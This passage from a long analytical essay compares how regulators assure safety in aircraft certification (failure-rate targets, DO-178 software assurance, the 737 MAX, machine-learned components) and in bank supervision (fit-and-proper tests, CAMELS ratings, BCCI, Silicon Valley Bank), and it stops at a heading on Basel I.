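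Concorde is weaker evidence, because a single accident can't establish how dangerous it was. It differed from earlier airliners in its wing, speed, altitude and materials, and Downer considers its record an order of magnitude worse than theirs. By his count it made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. But even an airplane that averaged one crash per million flights would have about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

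Downer's idea of slow change is also hard to define. He acknowledges research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. If every successful change counts as modest because it succeeded, the theory can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't help a regulator who must classify a change before knowing how it turns out. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer concedes that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification", which leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgment and culture. He wrote after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out bolts. He thought such a basic error suggested that Boeing's culture was deteriorating.

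### The case for keeping the calculations

Defenders of quantified assessment can accept much of this history, because the official method doesn't rely on calculation alone. The FAA tells applicants that numbers supplement engineering judgment and that a calculation alone is generally not enough when a failure would be catastrophic. Its guidance also includes a route for systems similar to earlier designs, which requires the applicant to verify the similarity. The FAA is therefore more open about its reliance on past experience than Downer suggests. It keeps the Concorde-era figures because, combined with fail-safe design, they have produced acceptable results in service.

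Service experience also can't help an engineer choose between two designs that have never flown, but a fault tree can, even if its failure rates are rough. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, defend probabilistic models for software-based systems on the broader ground that society needs assurance that systems whose failure could have massive consequences are good enough. Anyone who refuses to calculate must still judge whether a system is good enough, but less explicitly.

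Neither side can verify the individual one-in-a-billion figures directly. That would take three billion flight hours without the failure for 95 percent confidence. The combined target for all system failures, 10⁻⁷ per hour, takes only 30 million, which a fleet of 1,000 airplanes can fly in ten years. Service experience can therefore show that a widely used airplane meets the overall target, but the division of that target among 100 failure conditions remains an assumption. For a new type with no close predecessor, the regulator can check neither the overall target nor the individual figures when it has to decide.

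### Accident rates and flight-hours

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 how the risk to airline passengers had fallen worldwide.

| Period | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
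| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Accident investigation contributed, as did better pilot training, air traffic control, weather forecasting and warnings of nearby terrain. The totals don't separate the effects of these from those of certification.

This learning drew on a very large record. Boeing's annual summaries of large Western-built jets covered more than a billion flight-hours and about 600 fatal accidents between 1959 and the late 2010s. Airlines and regulators also built systems to record close calls, which added evidence without deaths.

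### When learning from accidents costs too much

These lessons came from fatal crashes, although each crash usually killed at most a few hundred people and left most of the fleet flying. Edward Teller's committee refused to learn about reactors this way. Its objection applies to any technology whose first serious accident could do irreparable harm, or more harm than society would accept for the sake of learning from it. The objection holds even when few accidents are expected, because the first one may come early.

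Even if people were willing to accept reactor accidents, they would learn from them more slowly than from aircraft accidents. Downer points out that only about 400 power reactors were operating worldwide in 2011, and that they varied widely, even within the same design. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that those accidents were little evidence about the safety of other plants. If they were right, years of safe operation at one plant are also little evidence that another is safe. Downer cites counts of roughly one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

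## Process requirements for software that cannot be tested enough

When aircraft began using computers, regulators had to deal with software, a component that never wears out. A program fails in situations its programmers handled wrongly, and it fails again whenever exactly the same situation recurs. A safety factor doesn't help with this kind of failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much stress, so an engineer can't protect it by adding strength.

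A regulator can't realistically run the software until it is clear how often those situations arise. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a program meets the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight-hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. STAT T&E COE, a US military center for test statistics, calls this calculation the "three times rule" and warns that it doesn't control the chance of rejecting a good product. A program that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

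### Ways to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten testing, including running many copies at once. They thought hardware costs would rarely allow more than ten. Computing is now cheap enough that a company could simulate flights on 100,000 machines and finish the 340,000 years of testing in about three and a half. But the simulated flights would have to contain the same rare situations as real ones, in the same proportions, and something would have to check every output. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

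Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, testing it to a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions takes 1.3 years. For a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second, the same calculation gives 1.14 million years.

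Another shortcut is to extrapolate from the effect of past repairs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the same limit, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

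Engineers have also tried having separate teams write versions of the same program and having the computer use the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, partly because programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. Testing would miss a weaker correlation between failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would claim a reliability over 300 times better than the real one.

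Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer already believes. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer who concludes from that test that the program will probably last a million hours must have believed so before the test.

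Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, which were to accept a failure rate high enough for tests to confirm or to give up measuring it. British nuclear regulators chose the first and aviation regulators the second. Littlewood and Strigini report a British guideline that nobody may assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 times it is needed. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure can support a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, and separate equipment has to provide the rest of the protection.

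### How DO-178 works

The American standards body RTCA publishes the aviation standard for software as DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12. The standard's drafters considered and rejected numerical limits on software errors because they did not trust any existing method of estimating how likely such errors were. They wrote a standard for process assurance instead, so regulators judge the software by how rigorously the manufacturer developed and checked it.

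The second revision, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for about two decades, according to Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*. Regulators recognized its successor, DO-178C, in 2013. Manufacturers may propose another method, but EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires it to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.)

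Engineers first assign the software a level based on what would happen to the airplane if the software failed. They don't have to estimate how likely the failure is. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C, 43 of them about verification. Fewer objectives apply at the lower levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
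|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The Lauda Air crash showed that a thrust reverser opening in flight can destroy an airplane, so the software that unlocks it belongs at Level A. A requirement for that software might be to unlock the reverser only when the left wheels carry weight, the right wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the lever.

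AFuzion's *DO-178C Introduction White Paper* describes a planning stage in which the manufacturer prepares five plans and three standards before writing any code. These cover matters such as how the company will develop and test the software and track changes to it. Engineers then break each requirement into smaller ones, detailed enough to program from, and record which lines of code carry out each one. Someone other than the author checks that the work at each step is accurate and agrees with the step before. Reviewers can also use the records to trace code back to requirements, and the manufacturer has to justify or remove any code that serves none.

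Testers write their tests from the requirement rather than from the code, and include abnormal inputs such as a dead wheel sensor. Then they measure how much of the code the tests ran. A single test in which all three conditions hold can run every statement, which would satisfy Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the reverser stays locked. Level A needs at least four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. With 20 such conditions, 21 tests would be enough, although there are more than a million combinations. At Level A, the manufacturer must also check any instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to the source code.

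If an engineer later changes the requirement, they can use the records to find which code and tests to revisit. An inspector can check all of this from documents.

### What evidence of care can support

None of these steps produces a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice provides far less assurance than the most critical software needs. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone could confirm the earlier products were successes, which would itself take an enormous amount of flying.

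Process evidence does have one advantage over test hours. If it justified 99 percent confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, the fleet would have at least a 99 percent chance of never having a dangerous software failure, however long it flew, whereas confidence based only on a failure-free test shrinks as the period ahead gets longer. But by the formula above, 99 percent confidence from process evidence would take 98 successful projects in a row, so in practice regulators rely on judgment. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can verify, quotes a British official admitting that his agency couldn't "fully" verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

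The service record is much better than this argument might suggest. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. The record can't show which of the standard's 71 objectives are responsible for this. It also depends on what counts as a software failure, because a program can meet its requirements and still cause a crash.

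For example, if an airplane touches down on one side first, software that correctly follows the thrust-reverser requirement will hold the reverser closed when the pilot needs it, and will still pass every test. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on its right wheels, and its computers kept the reversers and the wing's spoilers from deploying for about nine seconds, until the left wheels came down. The airplane ran off the runway and two people died, though the crew's speed and a shift in the wind also contributed.

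### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The airplane had a new function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing added it to make the airplane handle like earlier 737s. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS, working as Boeing had specified, pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

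The main errors came earlier. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The FAA's rule against single failures covers catastrophic conditions but not major ones, so the classification let Boeing connect MCAS to one sensor at a time, although the airplane had two. A "major" classification by itself also requires only Level C software. More thorough testing of the code would not have helped, because the tests would only have confirmed that the code met the same specification.

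Boeing's classification depended on pilots recognizing and correcting the problem within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption did not include the sensor failure, which also set off a stall warning and false airspeed and altitude alerts. Indonesian investigators found that the assumption was wrong even though it followed industry guidelines. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

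The FAA might have caught these errors, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about this change. In 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether delegating the work was safe, and that nobody had assessed the function as a whole. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

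When the FAA let the airplane fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never to overpower the pilots. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and barred the agency from delegating decisions on critical design features until it had checked the assumptions about human behavior.

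The FAA's 2024 guidance implements another of the act's instructions, on documenting failures and pilots' response times. The manufacturer should ask specialists whether a crew would respond in time and verify that the warning will appear. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the manufacturer can't rely on the crew to respond, it has to change the task or the system. These reforms address the mistakes made with MCAS, but manufacturers still can't test the response to a failure that no one has imagined.

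### Machine-learned components

A machine-learned component lacks the chain of requirements that DO-178 relies on. For example, the behavior of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image depends on millions of weights, numbers that a computer adjusted during training until the answers were mostly right. No engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. The program that does the arithmetic is conventional, but it has so few decisions that one image may run nearly all of it, so full test coverage of the code is almost no evidence that the network recognizes runways.

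EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which moves many of the checks from the code to the data. The developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the types of runway, weather and light, and shows that the training data cover them and are correctly labelled. The developer then measures performance on separate data kept for the final test, and checks that small changes to an image do not disrupt the result. The developer must also show that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules of this kind. They cover components that assist people or work alongside them, and exclude techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

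The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes components that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. The second kind is harder to certify, because the version in flight may differ from the one an inspector approved. The roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing certification methods where possible.

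Checks on data provide weaker evidence than checks on code. A reviewer can trace the reverser requirement to the line of code that implements it, but two networks trained on the same well-documented images can fail on different runways. EASA also expects an alternative to DO-178 to provide an "equivalent level of software safety", which is hard to establish because DO-178 gives no failure rate for comparison.

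For very small networks, engineers can sometimes prove that a dangerous output is impossible over a defined range of inputs. Researchers did this for an experimental collision-avoidance network of about 300 neurons, but Levy and Perl say that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand. A more practical option is to add a simple monitor, written as conventional software, that limits what the network can command. The manufacturer can then apply Level A to the monitor, provided someone can specify which commands are dangerous.

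### Certifying AI by sampling

Levy and Perl, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that AI laws require evidence of safety without saying how much risk is acceptable. They say regulators should publish a maximum failure rate and certify each system by sampling, the option that aviation rejected. The regulator would also define which variations in input, such as glare or a scratched lens, the system must tolerate. An auditor could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, including after each update.

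Their method takes an input that the system classifies correctly, alters it at random many times and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the method uses the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It then averages the result over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. On a small network where researchers could compute the exact figure, the estimates were less than 1 percent off.

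Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but don't give the number of samples required. Their margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the truth. With 99 percent confidence, shrinking that margin to 10⁻⁹ takes

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images. At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years. A simple count with no failures is much more efficient and needs about 4.6 billion images, but only for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per image. A camera takes thousands of images an hour, so an hourly limit is stricter still.

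The bell curve may also fit the scores well near the average but poorly far from it. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations out, where a few thousand samples provide no data, so the estimate has to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation, and an estimate within 1 percent on a small network does not show that the extrapolation works for rare failures.

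Sampling is much more useful for modest claims. If a system completes 30,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 uses on average, the same limit as for British nuclear software. The calculation does not assume that results follow a bell curve. The trials must have the same mix of cases as real use, the system must not change, and the testers must be able to recognize a failure. A camera that inspects parts on a production line could meet those conditions. So could a braking system's vision in specified weather, if other equipment covers the remaining risk.

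A general-purpose language model meets these conditions only for narrow, fixed tasks. Its users choose the inputs, and some deliberately look for ones that make it misbehave, whereas Levy and Perl's method covers random errors and excludes attacks. They acknowledge that their bell-curve assumption often fails when they introduce typing errors into a language model's input. They also cite research in which small changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A certificate based on one set of phrasings would therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves when users choose others.

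## Fit-and-proper tests and bank examination

Under DO-178, regulators judge software by how carefully a company developed it. Bank supervisors also judge the people who run a bank, much as steamboat inspectors, on a small scale, judged engineers before licensing them. The US national banking laws of 1863 and 1864 created the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official who charters national banks and sends examiners to inspect them.

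The Comptroller could charter a new bank without estimating the chance that it would fail. Founders in a small town had to raise at least $50,000, and those in a city of more than 50,000 people had to raise $200,000, whatever loans they planned to make. If the bank failed, its shareholders could owe creditors up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing what they had invested. The Comptroller could also reject founders if he had reason to believe they wanted the bank for something other than legitimate banking. In 1935 Congress made the "general character" of a bank's management a factor in deciding whether to insure its deposits.

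New banks now go through stages much like those of a reactor license. In August 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced a procedure under which it aims to give contingent authorization within 120 days of an adequate application and final approval within the following 12 months (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). It then checks that the founders have met every condition before the bank opens, while there are still no depositors who could be harmed.

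### Examination and private pressure

Examiners counted a bank's cash, read its loan files and could question its officers under oath. Until 1913 they earned a fee for each bank they examined, based on its capital, so an examiner who worked quickly earned more. Congress then put them on salaries, as it had done with steamboat inspectors in 1852.

For a long time, the formal penalties were so severe that supervisors rarely wanted to use them. The Comptroller could sue to end a bank's charter, and from the 1930s the FDIC could end its insurance, but either step might destroy the bank. Examiners therefore listed faults in a confidential report and pressed the directors to correct them. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a rule by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, cites 1951 instructions to examiners that describe the comments on "matters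 requiring attention" as one of the most important parts of the report.

In 1966 Congress let the banking agencies order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", but did not define the term. John Horne, who then headed the agency for savings institutions, defined it as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Some courts later adopted this definition, under which an examiner could act against a practice without showing that it would probably cause a loss.

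The Bank of England relied even more on private pressure. Before 1979 Britain had no general licensing law for companies that took deposits. Officials in a small office at the Bank talked regularly with the heads of the merchant banks and discount houses, which needed the Bank's goodwill to do business in London. A hint that the Governor disapproved was often enough to make a firm change what it was doing.

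This worked in a small circle of firms that depended on the Bank. But in the early 1970s, dozens of "fringe" banks outside the circle borrowed short-term money and lent it to property developers. When property prices fell, the Bank had to organize a rescue by the large commercial banks. The Banking Act 1979 introduced licensing, but the Bank supervised "recognized" banks of high reputation more lightly than other deposit-takers. One of the recognized banks, Johnson Matthey Bankers, collapsed in 1984 after making bad loans, and the Bank bought it for £1. The Banking Act 1987 applied the same criteria to all banks.

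### Deciding who is fit and proper

A fit-and-proper test checks the honesty, competence and financial soundness of those who will own or run a licensed business. The 1987 act covered every director, manager and controller of a bank, including large shareholders. The Bank of England assessed whether each person was honest, competent and diligent enough for their particular job, and whether their role might threaten depositors. It could consider fraud, violence, breaches of financial law and deceitful or oppressive business practices.

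Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, now apply a similar test to senior managers:

1. The bank names a candidate and sets out what that person will be responsible for.
2. It checks the candidate's criminal record and obtains references covering the past six years. The candidate must disclose relevant matters such as investigations, lawsuits and insolvencies.
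3. The regulators compare this evidence with the demands of the job, and may interview the candidate.
4. They approve the candidate, sometimes with conditions or a time limit, or refuse. The candidate or the bank can take a refusal to a tribunal.

British regulators consider how serious, relevant and recent a candidate's conviction is, and don't automatically disqualify anyone who has one. American law is stricter about crimes of dishonesty, requiring anyone convicted of one to get official consent before working at an insured bank, except for some minor or old offenses. But American agencies mainly check founders, buyers of a controlling stake, and new directors and senior executives at new or troubled banks. They don't approve every new director of a healthy bank.

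Removing someone is harder than refusing them at the start, because an applicant has to satisfy the regulator, while the regulator has to make the case for removing someone already in the job. To remove an American banker, an agency must generally show misconduct, a resulting harm or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

Competence is also hard to judge in advance. In 2010 a British regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank after a 90-minute interview, though it insisted on experienced deputies. In 2013 regulators found that the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Much of the shortfall came from a merger before Flowers became chair, so a better chair might not have prevented it. Even so, the regulator had approved him on little evidence.

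### How examiners reach a CAMELS rating

American agencies agreed in 1979 on a common way to summarize a bank examination. Examiners now rate six parts of a bank, whose initials spell CAMELS, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), then give the bank an overall, or composite, rating on the same scale. The agencies added the last of the six, sensitivity to market risk, in 1996. The table shows ratings for an imaginary bank.

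| Component | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Equity available to absorb losses | 1 |
| Assets | Quality of loans and investments | 2 |
| Management | Competence of directors and managers, controls, response to past criticism | 3 |
| Earnings | Profits and how dependable they are | 2 |
| Liquidity | Cash and borrowing available if depositors withdraw money | 2 |
| Sensitivity | Possible losses from changes in interest rates and other market prices | 2 |

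Even the components that rely heavily on numbers depend on judgment. To rate a bank's assets, an examiner reads a sample of loan files and classifies weak loans as substandard, doubtful or loss. A traditional summary adds 20 percent of substandard loans, 50 percent of doubtful loans and all of the losses. A bank with $30 million of substandard loans, $6 million of doubtful loans and $2 million of losses has a weighted total of $11 million, or 11 percent of capital if its capital is $100 million. If another examiner moved $10 million from substandard to doubtful, the figure would rise to 14 percent, even though the loans were the same.

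Under the 1996 rules, examiners give management "special consideration" when they set the composite, rather than averaging the ratings. The imaginary bank's ratings average exactly 2, but examiners could rate it 3 if they thought its poor controls would cause trouble later. The agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025, reported in the Federal Register (2026), suggested that management had the most influence on the composite.

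A bank with less than $6 billion in assets needs a rating of 1 or 2 for both management and the composite, among other conditions, to be examined every 18 months instead of every 12 (Sheppard, *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion*, 2026). The Federal Register notice cites research in which ratings gave more information about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone, and other research which found that downgraded banks increased their lending much less. A rating can therefore change the risk it describes, which makes its accuracy hard to check.

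### Comparing examiners

State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, and Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared their ratings of the same banks in *Inconsistent Regulators*. The law sets the timing of the rotation, so a regulator couldn't choose to examine a bank only when it looked weak. A consistent difference in ratings therefore had to come mainly from the examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better.

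The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns on assets under federal examiners. In an early draft, Agarwal and colleagues found more failures and problem banks in states whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners.

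The rotation is good evidence that two examiners applying the same rules can reach different ratings. It doesn't by itself show which examiner was right, but a later version of the paper found that a state regulator's leniency toward a bank predicted severe distress at that bank, which suggests that at least some state ratings were too generous. In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought that industry capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they oversee, could explain some of the differences. In the later version, they attributed the gap to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

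More supervision seems to reduce risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with banks of similar size that have many larger neighbors in their own districts. Comparing closely supervised banks with all others would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similar-sized banks outside the top five.

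The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and their performance fell less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. The economists measured risk and performance because failures were too rare to compare. Their result supports spending more hours on supervision, but it doesn't show which of the examiners' activities helped. They also did not test whether examiners can identify the few banks that will fail.

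### BCCI and false assurances

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows how a dishonest owner can pass an integrity test. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972 and ran it largely from London, but its main companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. No single supervisor oversaw the whole group. In 1980 the Bank of England refused to recognize BCCI as a bank but licensed it as a deposit-taker, relying partly on Luxembourg's supervisors to judge its management.

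In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington banking company after they and their lawyers gave assurances that BCCI would not control it. Several of the investors were secretly acting for BCCI, and a background check on them could find nothing wrong because it did not examine BCCI itself.

The Bank of England was also slow to act after evidence appeared. BCCI pleaded guilty to laundering drug money in Florida in January 1990, and that spring its auditors reported transactions that looked false or deceitful. The Bank supported a rescue by Abu Dhabi, the main shareholder, and closed BCCI only in July 1991, after the auditors had documented massive fraud. Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry later criticized the Bank's supervision. Calculating BCCI's risk would not have helped much, because the calculation would have relied on the same false accounts.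 In 1992, international supervisors responded by setting a standard that one home authority should oversee an international bank's whole business.

### Silicon Valley Bank and unfinished corrections

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to the main facts. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with deposits above the insured limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

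The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough to get it to correct the ones they found. Examiners had criticized how the bank managed liquidity in late 2021 and lowered its management rating in August 2022. They were still preparing an informal enforcement agreement when the bank failed with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

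The review also blamed changes in 2019 that relaxed the rules for all but the largest banks, and what KQED describes as a cultural shift toward less assertive supervision. Examiners had the discretion to act but were too slow to use it. Another reading is that they spent too much effort on faults in procedures and too little on interest rates and uninsured deposits, and this reading has shaped American policy since 2025.

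### Narrowing examiners' discretion

In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to concentrate examinations on "material financial risks". That December, before the rule was final, the FDIC told examiners in a memo to rewrite or close existing findings that did not match the new focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*. The agencies issued the final rule in August 2026, effective November 2. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

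Under the rule, an imprudent practice that has not yet done material harm is unsafe or unsound only if it is "likely" to harm the bank's finances materially or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention on weaker evidence, if they could reasonably expect such harm under foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one if the bank has broken a banking law. They can mention smaller weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but may not require or even suggest that the bank correct them.

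This replaces Horne's "possible consequences" with a judgment of probability. Commenters suggested thresholds of 10 or 51 percent, but the OCC and FDIC refused to set one because nobody can precisely quantify the probability of future events. They also refused to set a time horizon. Examiners can often establish that a bank's controls are poor, but now they must also argue that poor controls will probably lead to serious losses. That is hard to do early, when problems are easiest to correct. Some critics pointed out that a rare event with enormous consequences may never qualify as likely.

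The agencies reply that examiners who pursue every flaw in a bank's paperwork can miss the faults that would cause the bank to fail. They argue that their standard for matters requiring attention could have covered Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That may be true, but the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had also failed to get the bank to correct known faults. Under the new rule, a bank's failure to correct a matter requiring attention is not, by itself, an unsafe or unsound practice.

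A separate proposal from May 2026 would change CAMELS in the same direction. It would end the special consideration given to management and drop responsiveness to supervisors' recommendations from the factors for rating it. Weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only if it created material financial risk. The imaginary bank above would then probably get a 2 overall. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would make regulators miss clear signs of future problems. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal does not define "material financial risk" (Kyle Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*).

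The case for limiting discretion is stronger because the ratings are secret. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks generally cannot challenge them in public. Outsiders also can't see whether an examiner was careless or too friendly with a bank. But publishing a bad rating could itself make a bank fail by starting a run. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise suggested by some commenters, in which the agencies would publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. That would let researchers compare ratings with later results, though a bank that remained weak after six months could still face a run.

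Evidence from bank examinations suggests that broad discretion is most useful for spotting problems that no formula covers. It is least reliable when examiners must decide how severe a problem is or when to force a correction. Deadlines for correcting faults, with automatic consequences for missing them, would address the delay at Silicon Valley Bank more directly than a narrower definition of what counts as a fault.

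### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC has stationed inspectors full-time at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it extended the program after Three Mile Island. A plant usually has at least two, who can enter almost any area without notice, watch operators at work and read maintenance records. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant, partly to keep them from becoming too close to its staff. The OCC has similarly kept teams of examiners at the largest banks.

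Unlike bank examiners, the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports and grades its findings by color. For many findings, it uses the plant's PRA to calculate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is green, the mildest grade, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. The calculation helps the agency decide how strongly to respond, but inspectors don't need it to notice a leaking valve or tell the operator about it.

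Inspectors permanently stationed at a site can still miss a fault. The hole at Davis-Besse grew for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The top of the reactor vessel was accessible only during shutdowns, and deposits of boric acid from the leaking coolant covered the damage.

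## Bank capital rules from fixed risk weights to banks' own models

Bank examiners can miss a serious fault, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did, but a bank's capital protects its depositors even then. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of loans, funded with $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay every depositor, whether the cause was a recession, a fraud or an earthquake. Only losses above $8 million reach the depositors or their insurer.

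A supervisor can therefore set a capital requirement without foreseeing what will go wrong, but still has to judge how large the losses might be and measure the capital. Measuring capital is harder than measuring a boiler plate, because equity is the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, and someone has to value the assets. At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank reported about $16 billion of equity. It did not have to deduct about $15 billion of losses on bonds, because it planned to hold them until they matured.

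### Basel I and its fixed weights

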